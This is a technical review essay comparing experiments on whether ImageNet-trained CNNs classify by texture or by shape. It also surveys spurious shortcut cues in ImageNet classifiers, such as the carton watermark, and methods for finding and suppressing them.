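If a heat map for "tabby cat" covers the cat, the network may have used the animal's outline, the pattern of its fur or its colour. These occupy the same pixels, so hiding those pixels removes all three. Swapping the background doesn't separate them either, since the whole cat moves to the new picture. To find out which property the network used, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others fixed.

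The best-known experiment on this question found that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 mostly go by texture. Newer ones found that ResNet-50 depends more on small-scale shape than on texture, or that it recognises the two about equally well. These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different things and define texture differently.

### Cats with elephant skin

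Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture point to different classes. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They started with 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all from 16 broad categories such as "cat", "clock" and "bottle". They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They left 80 of these images out of the analysis because both sources came from the same category. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly.

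For the cat with elephant skin mentioned earlier, a ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 64% probability, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Ten people also classified the images. They saw each one for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The results use a ratio that leaves out every answer matching neither the shape nor the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

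| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) repeated the test and reported the raw rates. Their ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's for 48.4%. The omitted answers, which matched neither, made up about 40% of the total. VGG-16 chose the shape's category for 7.6% and the texture's for 60.1%.

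Geirhos and colleagues had also tried simpler pictures, such as black silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But these look nothing like the training photos, so a network might fail on them even if it normally relies on shape. Style transfer avoids some of this problem because the results look more like natural images, but it also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut each texture to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' bias toward texture was weaker on these images, which suggests that style transfer accounts for part of the original result.

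### Classifying from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that cannot use an object's overall shape. BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 ones, so each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. It scores every patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring how the patches are arranged.

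With 17-pixel patches, the right class was among BagNet's top five answers for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet images, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks rely on them.

There is more direct evidence for VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photos with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps the local patterns but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while many of the pictures became hard for people to recognise. This comparison favours VGG, because the algorithm works by preserving the statistics of a VGG network's own feature maps. A separate test avoids this problem. If a network simply adds up evidence from patches, hiding several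 at once should change the score by the sum of their individual effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper networks.

BagNet's heat maps also explain other networks well. When Brendel and Bethge hid the hundred 8 × 8 patches that BagNet-17 ranked highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.26. The best of four white-box maps lowered it only to 0.38. The two networks seem to rely on the same parts of the image, though they could be using different properties of those parts.

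Small patches can also contain more than texture. The patches with the strongest evidence included flamingos' beaks and typewriter keys, and eyes and legs mattered for animals. A 33-pixel patch can hold a whole eye, which most people would call a shape.

### Training on repainted images

To test whether the training images cause the preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A photo's texture then gave no information about its class. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. ResNet-50 still reached 79.0% on the repainted version.

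After this training, ResNet-50 classified by shape in 81% of its cue-conflict decisions, up from 22%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the bias toward texture comes from the training data rather than the architecture. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, had a similar bias, so the bias isn't specific to ImageNet.

The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photos repainted in the styles of paintings, had learned to ignore texture, but not necessarily to use overall shape. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with sets of three images, each made up of a photo and two scrambled versions with the same local patterns. The task is to pick the odd one out, and a network's choice is the image whose final-layer features differ most from those of the other two. Humans got 85.5% right,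 an ordinary ResNet-50 69.4%, and the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet 52.6%, where guessing would give 33%. In a white-box map for a photo of an owl, a network trained on stylised images was still most sensitive around the eye, a local detail that survives repainting.

A model that can tell a scrambled photo from an intact one may not use the layout to classify it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine categories gives about 1%. BagNets scored close to that. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias in the cue-conflict test but had little or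 no effect on this score.

Other kinds of training did affect the anagram score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size trained to match images with text (SigLIP) scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were within two points of each other. Across 86 models, the anagram score and the cue-conflict ratio correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

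### The training recipe matters without any paintings

Repainting the training images is a drastic intervention. Hermann and colleagues got a large part of the same effect by changing ordinary settings. The standard recipe trains on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photo. Such crops often cut off the object's outline but leave plenty of its texture, so the outline becomes a less reliable cue. Training on crops from the centre of the photo instead raised the shape bias, and so did distorting the colours, blurring the images and adding noise:

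| ResNet-50 trained with | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Centre crops | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% | 70.7% |
| Random crops, colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| The same, with larger crops, stronger distortions and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

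Centre crops had a similar effect on VGG-16, raising its shape bias from 11.2% to 15.8% and lowering its accuracy from 71.8% to 62.5%. These changes reduce accuracy, at least on ordinary photos like those in ImageNet, which may be why nobody had much reason to change the standard recipe.

A network that prefers texture still computes a good deal about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of its last convolutional block. The classifier identified the shape category of a cue-conflict image 66% of the time and the texture category 81% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Shape accuracy dropped after the next step, average pooling, which discards the positions of the features. The network therefore does detect shape, and its preference for texture comes partly from how its last layers process that information.

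### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question whether the cue-conflict test measures texture at all. The transferred texture also includes colours and pieces of outline, and it fills the background as well as the object, so the network receives more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. Participants in the original study had to click on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

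Instead of making cues compete, they weaken one at a time and measure how much accuracy is left. They took 50 photos for each of the same 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and altered them in four ways:

- To break up global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To break up local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
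- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 was trained with Wightman and colleagues' recipe, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with captions.

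| | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 depends most on local shape. Human performance also dropped most with the 6 × 6 shuffle, but far less than the network's did. CLIP's results were closest to the human ones. Burgert and colleagues did not test VGG.

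The 80% and the 28% don't give a fair comparison of texture and shape, though, because the filter was weaker than the shuffle. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements on ImageNet photos, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have hurt performance much more, but they chose a gentler one because the stronger filter would also have blurred the outlines. The experiment shows that a standard ResNet-50 can tolerate a moderate loss of texture, but not how it would perform with no texture at all.

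Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp lines where the pieces meet. The network may react to these lines, as a ResNet-50 did to the black patches that made it predict "crossword puzzle". Burgert and colleagues checked this by drawing the lines onto unshuffled photos. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone brought the standard ResNet-50 down to 54%, and shuffling brought it down to 7%. For the modern ResNet-50, the figures were 55% and 34%, so the lines could explain most of its loss. But the lines also interrupt some contours, so part of their effect is a real loss of shape.

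The modern recipe's advantage is open to a similar doubt. The blanked-out and pasted-in rectangles in its training images look a little like the cuts in shuffled ones, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap. The network may have learned to rely less on local shape, or it may simply have become used to pictures with cuts in them. Their scoring rule, which counted an answer only if its probability was above 50%, matters less. Accepting the top answer regardless of its probability still leaves a large gap under the 6 × 6 shuffle, with 36% for the standard network and 67% for the modern one.

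Texture matters more with all 1,000 ImageNet classes than with 16 broad ones. This makes sense, because coat texture may not be needed to tell a dog from a truck but can help to tell one breed from another. Averaged over the 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 still kept 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, but only 24% with local shape broken up. Breaking up local shape did more harm than suppressing texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions include "zebra", "corn", "stone wall" and "spider's web".

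The pattern changes further outside everyday photos. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical sets, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Removing texture reduced performance more on satellite and aerial images than on medical images or everyday photos, presumably because fields and housing estates are largely repeated patterns from above. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the images and the task.

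### Testing each cue separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict test is unreliable but propose a different replacement. They object partly to the test's images. In a survey, people could identify the shape in 78% of the images but the texture in only 42%. The textures also contain shapes. The "bottle texture", for example, comes from a photo of many bottles side by side, so it includes entire bottle shapes.

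They also object that the cue-conflict test counts only the 16 chosen categories. If a network's top answer is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat", because there is no rabbit category. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, convolutional networks on average named the right shape for 4% of the images and the right texture for 21%, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted labels.

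Their other objection is that the ratio doesn't show how often a network recognises either shapes or textures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The ratio can therefore rise just because a network has become worse at textures. This happened with a ResNet-50, tested by Hermann and colleagues, that had learned its features by predicting how far a photo had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained on labels, mainly because it chose the texture less often. It chose the right shape hardly more often (14.2% against 13.5%). The ratio is still in use, for instance in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

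Kim and colleagues' own benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows the network one cue at a time. The shape images are white contours on black, drawn from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as "hourglass". The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object, for ten classes with distinctive surfaces, such as "strawberry" and "cheetah". People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each network, the score is the average of one over the rank of the correct label:

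$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct label comes first, the image contributes 1; if it comes second, 1/2; if it comes hundredth, 1/100. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network can do well or badly on both. Some of the results are below, next to the shape bias of the same networks in the cue-conflict test:

| | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias |
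|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.239 | 0.801 | 6.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, modern (A1) | 0.831 | 0.674 | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern (V2) | 0.747 | 0.739 | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones | 0.680 | 0.537 | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.429 | 0.503 | 73.8% |

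The standard ResNet-50 recognises contours and textures almost equally well, while VGG-16 does better on textures. A1 is one of the training recipes of Wightman and colleagues, and the settings listed for V2 match PyTorch's newer recipe. Both recipes made ResNet-50 much better at recognising contours and somewhat better at recognising textures. The cue-conflict ratio still moved slightly towards texture, so the ratio alone does not reflect the improvement on shape.

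Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it, had the opposite result. Its strongest form gave the highest shape bias in the table, 73.8%, but that network recognised both contours and textures less well than the standard one.

Geirhos and colleagues reported that the training used for the fine-tuned network slightly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, from 76.13% to 76.72%. But Kim and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network's shape bias was almost back to that of an ordinary network. The improvement therefore didn't come from a lasting preference for shape over texture in the cue-conflict test.

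REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. It tests shape and texture on different classes, so ResNet-50's score of 0.56 on each doesn't mean that it uses both equally when it classifies a cat. White contours on black also look very different from ordinary photos, which is the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks recognise their images fairly well, with 46% accuracy on shapes and 63% on textures. The networks are therefore unlikely to be failing completely on this format, but modern networks may still score higher on shape partly because they handle unusual pictures better in general.

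They criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture and for relying on ratios. The complaint about texture is fair, because the filter leaves a lot of it in the images. The complaint about ratios is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues avoid the 8-and-2 problem by dividing a network's accuracy by its own accuracy on unaltered photos and reporting each cue separately.

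Kim and colleagues also ran several benchmarks on 32 ResNet-50s with different training. They expected shape-focused training to produce a stronger preference for shape, and on REFINED-BIAS it did. Burgert and colleagues' method did not show this, and for training on images with conflicting cues it pointed towards texture. Kim and colleagues count this against the method, but their argument assumes that such training works as intended, and the odd-one-out and anagram tests give reason to doubt that. A network trained on paintings may be better at recognising contours and still lose much of its accuracy when the pieces of a photo are shuffled.

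### What the disagreement comes down to

The answer depends largely on how texture and shape are defined. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and note that such a region can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues count the parts of an object as local shape. A small patch of fur fits both descriptions because it is a repeating pattern of short edges with particular directions and spacing.

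Style transfer changes all of this small-scale content at once. When it gives a cat the skin of an elephant, it keeps the outline but replaces most of the fine detail of the eyes, nose and whiskers with wrinkles. A network that normally recognises cats by such details would lose its evidence for "cat" and classify the image as an elephant. In the cue-conflict test, this would count as a preference for texture, even though the 6 × 6 shuffle would show that the network relies on local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that this happened in the original experiment, and it seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two results.

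The tests also measure different things, even when they use the same definitions. Cue conflict measures preference, meaning which cue determines the label when two disagree, while suppression measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy the network loses without a cue. Suppose a network has 16 categories, a cat's shape adds 4 to the logit for "cat", its fur adds 5, and all other logits are 0. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 5 to the logit for "elephant", "cat" has only 4, so the network follows texture in every such conflict and its shape bias is 0%. But if the fur is removed from an ordinary cat photo and not replaced, "cat" still leads by 4 and has a probability of 78%, so the network loses no accuracy without texture.

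Both measures are useful for studying shortcuts. A classifier's preference for texture matters when an image contains a misleading texture, such as a leopard-skin print on a cushion, while its reliance on texture matters when the texture is missing, as in a blurred photo.

When an image of one object is given the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 or VGG-16 usually classifies it by texture, and people don't. Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in networks they trained themselves, which supports the original result. The broader claim that these networks recognise objects by texture instead of shape does not hold up for ResNet-50. It computes shape information that a linear classifier can read out, recognises contours about as well as textures, and does very badly when photos are cut into small pieces and the pieces are shuffled.

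The standard ResNet-50 doesn't seem to depend strongly on how the larger parts fit together. It kept 83% of its accuracy when images were shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid. People kept 96.5%, so this result doesn't prove that the model uses a different strategy from people when the pieces are large enough to recognise on their own. The anagrams are a better test because their pieces fit either animal, and only the arrangement shows which one it is.

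The texture claim is more accurate for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50. VGG-16 had a stronger preference for texture in every cue-conflict comparison, recognised isolated textures better than contours, and came closest to classifying images by adding up evidence from independent patches. None of these studies tested VGG-16 on weakened textures or shuffled photos under Burgert and colleagues' protocol. Running that test on VGG-16 and on both sets of PyTorch's ResNet-50 weights would take little compute. Using several filter strengths would make it more informative, because the comparison between cues would no longer depend on how much of each cue the experimenter chose to remove.

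## Which particular shortcuts have been found in ImageNet classifiers, and can they be removed?

Researchers have found hundreds of cues that ImageNet classifiers associate with single classes. Bird feeders count as evidence for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and a Chinese watermark for "carton". Several methods reduce a network's reliance on a known cue, but suppressing one cue can increase errors caused by another.

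A cue specific to one class is harder to find than a general reliance on backgrounds or texture, because nobody knows what to test for. If the heat map for one photo of a carton highlights lettering across the image, the lettering may have mattered only in that photo. Finding out whether it matters for cartons in general requires combining the explanations of many images.

### Grouping heat maps

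Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters a large set of heat maps so that a person can look at a few examples from each cluster instead of every map. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. SpRAy makes its maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box method. The clustering step needs only the finished maps, so it could also run on black-box maps such as those from RISE.

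The method's best-known discovery also involves horses. About 20% of the horse photos in the PASCAL VOC training set carry a watermark, which can serve as a shortcut for "horse" (Hinns and Martens, 2025, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*). Anders, Weber and colleagues later searched ImageNet for such cues, but *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that they analysed only a few cues in a subset of 100 classes.

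SpRAy compares where the maps are bright, not what is there. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that moves from corner to corner would probably end up in several clusters. Their alternative, the Segment Attribution Table, groups heat-map scores by the name of the image part. A segmentation model first outlines parts such as "eyes" or "mane". If $A$ is the heat map and $M$ is 1 inside a part and 0 outside, the part's score is its average importance per pixel:

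$$\bar a = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} M_{x,y}}$$

The table ranks the parts of each image by the size of this score and averages the ranks over many images. It can be built from any heat map, so the procedure is black-box if the maps are, but Hinns and Martens used white-box maps. For a VGG-16 and 100 photos of Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, and the other top-ranked parts were also on the face.

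They then trained small networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photos. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the zebra photos carried it, but adding watermarks to the test images barely changed accuracy until that proportion passed 25%. With still more watermarks in training, a network relied on the watermark alone, classifying every watermarked zebra correctly and every unmarked one as a horse.

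This gain in sensitivity is useful, but Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" among the 12 part names they gave the segmentation model. The experiment shows that the table can rank a cue that someone already suspects. Without that word on the list, the table would have had no row for watermarks.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also start from a suspected cue, such as the land or water behind a bird. They compare three networks: the audited network, one trained to predict the cue, and one trained for the original task on data in which the cue is roughly uninformative. For each image, they rank the regions by importance to each network. They then use linear regression to remove from the first two rankings whatever can be predicted from the third. If the remainders agree, the audited network gives extra weight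 to the same regions as the network that predicts the cue. Finally, they cluster the images into groups with similar patterns.

The groups helped to find mistakes. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to pick the riskiest 20% of the other half. Those images contained well over 20% of the errors, for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The method as they ran it needs white-box access, because they used LRP to make the ResNet-50 maps. None of their five datasets was ImageNet, and they had deliberately strengthened the link between cue and label in all five.

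### Searching the features of a robust network

Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi looked for cues in the network's features instead of its heat maps, and used the results to build *Salient ImageNet*. A ResNet-50's features are the averages of its 2,048 final feature maps. If $r_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight for class $i$, the class's logit is

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{ij}\,r_j + b_i$$

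where $b_i$ is a constant. Singla and Feizi averaged $r_j$ over the training images that the network assigned to class $i$, and multiplied the average by $w_{ij}$. The result is the feature's typical contribution to the class. They kept the five features with the largest contributions for each class.

These features came from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, chosen because the features of such "robust" networks more often match something a person can recognise. For each feature, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated it most, a heat map for each, and altered versions in which an algorithm had amplified the feature. They judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. It counted as core if most chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

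The workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five features spurious. Singla and Feizi had chosen the classes on which several networks were most or least accurate, so the proportion of affected classes, 40%, is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

To avoid outlining each cue by hand, they used each feature's heat maps as masks for the 65 training images of the class that activated the feature most. A second group of workers compared the images with the strongest and weakest activations among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heat maps marked the same thing in both sets of images.

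### Adding noise to the cue

This search depends on the inside of the robust network, but testing another network requires only its answers. Singla and Feizi added random noise to the marked region and measured how much the accuracy fell. With $x$ for the image, $m$ for the mask and $z$ for the noise, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

They used moderate noise ($\sigma = 0.25$), which left the content recognisable. They avoided black patches, which can distort a standard network's predictions, as in the flatworm example.

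The clearest case was "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered images correctly. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. Water usually covers more of the picture than a head, so it could have received more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they compared regions with similar total amounts of noise.

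The large drop is good evidence that the network used the water, but the small drop is weaker evidence that it ignored the duck, because noise on the head leaves the body intact. Like occlusion, the test can miss duplicated evidence. It also used the 65 images with the strongest cue, so the network may rely on water less in an average photo of a drake.

For 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature did. This criterion is generous, because a class can meet it with one strong spurious feature and one weak core feature. Averaged over classes, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on core regions, for ResNet-50 and three other networks. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. That seems too strong, given that the ResNet-50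 tested on ImageNet-9 relied mostly on the object. The average for spurious regions comes only from classes that have such a feature, and from the photos that show it best.

### Photos that show the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful spurious features, meaning those that are enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. A bird feeder is harmful if the network labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

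They also used a robust ResNet-50, but looked for combinations of features. For each class, they multiplied the 2,048 features by their weights and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across the class's training photos. This suits cues that appear in only some photos. A bird feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photos and partly visible in another 15%, so it may add little to the class average but a lot to the differences between photos. When they ran both their method and Singla and Feizi's on the same robust network, only their own found the feeder among the top five candidates.

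To show what a combination represents, an algorithm started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase that combination's contribution. If the result showed a feeder without a bird and the network confidently labelled it "hummingbird", the feeder was probably harmful. One researcher reviewed ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the findings, 322 harmful features in 233 classes remained. Neuhaus and colleagues count 630 spurious features in 357 classes from the earlier search with single features, which covered all of ImageNet but used looser criteria.

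Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed the shortcuts with real photos, which avoids the artefacts of masks and noise. For each of 100 cues, they collected 75 photos that show the cue but not the object, a set they call Spurious ImageNet. Networks labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". They also labelled photos of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. ImageNet's validation images would reveal few of these mistakes, because few of them show a feeder without a hummingbird or graffiti without a freight car.

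Anyone with access to class scores can run this test on another network. The result is the chance that a random photo of the real object gets a higher class probability than a random photo of the cue alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet-1k, and 0.910 when trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus.

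These scores exaggerate how often the networks would fail on photos of feeders or graffiti in general, because a photo entered the set only if it misled at least two of four networks, one of which was the robust ResNet-50. The main results include neither a standard ResNet-50 nor a VGG.

### The watermark on the cartons

The best evidence about a standard ResNet-50 concerns a watermark. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many training photos of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. Heat maps for a ResNet-50 highlighted the characters. None of the validation photos of cartons has such a watermark, and the network classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% for all classes.

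To test the cue directly, Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", so its text differs from any in the carton photos. The experiment treats the classifiers as black boxes.

On these images, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and its average probability for "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%. It classified a goldfish and a pencil sharpener as cartons. The rise in "carton" can account for only part of the 26.7-point loss. The characters also cover the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, which would make the object harder to recognise anyway.

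The photos of actual cartons don't have this ambiguity. Writing across a carton should make it harder to recognise, yet accuracy on the class rose by 40 points. Li and colleagues found gains for every network they tested, including CLIP models, whose training data from the web also contains watermarked cartons. On average, accuracy on the carton class rose by 26.7 points, while accuracy over all classes fell by 10.7 points, much less than for the ResNet-50.

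*Mark My Words* (Bykov et al., 2023) disputes the common belief that Chinese watermarks affect only the "carton" class.

Training a ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reduced its accuracy loss on ImageNet-W from 26.7 to 14.8 points. Blanking out parts of the training images reduced it to 18.0, and blending pairs of images to 18.6. PyTorch's V2 recipe uses all three techniques, so the V2 network probably relies on the watermark less than V1 does, although Li and colleagues did not test the V2 network.

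### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

An obvious remedy for the watermark shortcut is to add the watermark to random training images, so that it no longer predicts "carton". Li and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, training only the last layer. They compared it with two other treatments, repainting images as in Stylized-ImageNet and swapping backgrounds, and with a combination of all three. The table shows losses and gains in percentage points. The background gap is the one from ImageNet-9.

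| Last layer trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Loss with watermark | "Carton" gain with watermark | Loss on stylised images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.39% | 25.40 | 30 | 69.43 | 5.19 |
| Random watermarks | 76.32% | 5.78 | 14 | 69.31 | 5.34 |
| Stylised images | 75.94% | 25.93 | 36 | 63.99 | 5.66 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 76.03% | 25.01 | 36 | 68.41 | 4.67 |
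| All three, with separate last layers | 76.25% | 6.18 | 10 | 61.00 | 3.82 |

Random watermarks removed more than three quarters of the loss and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. With each of the three single treatments, at least one other cue seemed to get stronger. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

On ImageNet, the evidence for this effect is thin. The class "carton" has only 50 validation images, so the rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three photos. The background gap grew by less than half a point. EIIL, a method that tries to infer which images contain a shortcut, produced a larger increase, raising the drop in accuracy with the watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy to 71.55%, so the network had become worse in general.

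The effect is clear on UrbanCars, a dataset Li and colleagues built to test for it. A ResNet-50 is trained to distinguish city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. After ordinary training, accuracy fell by about 15 points when only the background did not match, 11 when only the object did not match, and 69 when neither matched. When Li and colleagues used object labels to balance the training data, a mismatched object no longer lowered accuracy, but the loss from a mismatched background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

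Methods that guess at unlabelled cues were no safer. EIIL takes its guesses from a briefly trained reference network. After one pass through the data, that network mostly predicted the background. EIIL corrected for this, but the accuracy drop from misleading objects grew from 11.2 to 24.7 points. After two passes, the network relied more on the objects. EIIL then reduced the drop from misleading objects, but the drop from backgrounds grew from 15.3 to 21.5 points.

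Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. If a cue agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the training images, its strength is

$$s = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right class, subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one, and is correct when the total is above zero. Suppose the object's own features agree with the label 88% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%, which gives them strengths of 2.0, 2.9 and 2.2. If only the watermark points to the wrong class, the total is 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.7, and the model is correct. If training removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the model is wrong.

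The watermark's influence was 2.2 both times, but the background no longer outweighs it. When both cues mislead, removing the background's influence raises the total from −3.1 to −0.2, so the worst case improves even though some images that used to be classified correctly are now misclassified.

The UrbanCars results fit this account. After balancing, the network lost 60.2 points when only the background misled it and 62.4 when both cues did, so the object beside the car had almost no influence left. The loss when both cues misled it had fallen from 68.8 points, so "amplified reliance" on the background is a slightly misleading description of this case.

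Alavi confirmed the pattern with a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds that has a watermark as a second shortcut. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the hardest combination of cues from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised the latter to 98.2%. Seeing both the new errors and the overall improvement requires reporting accuracy on the worst group as well as for each cue separately.

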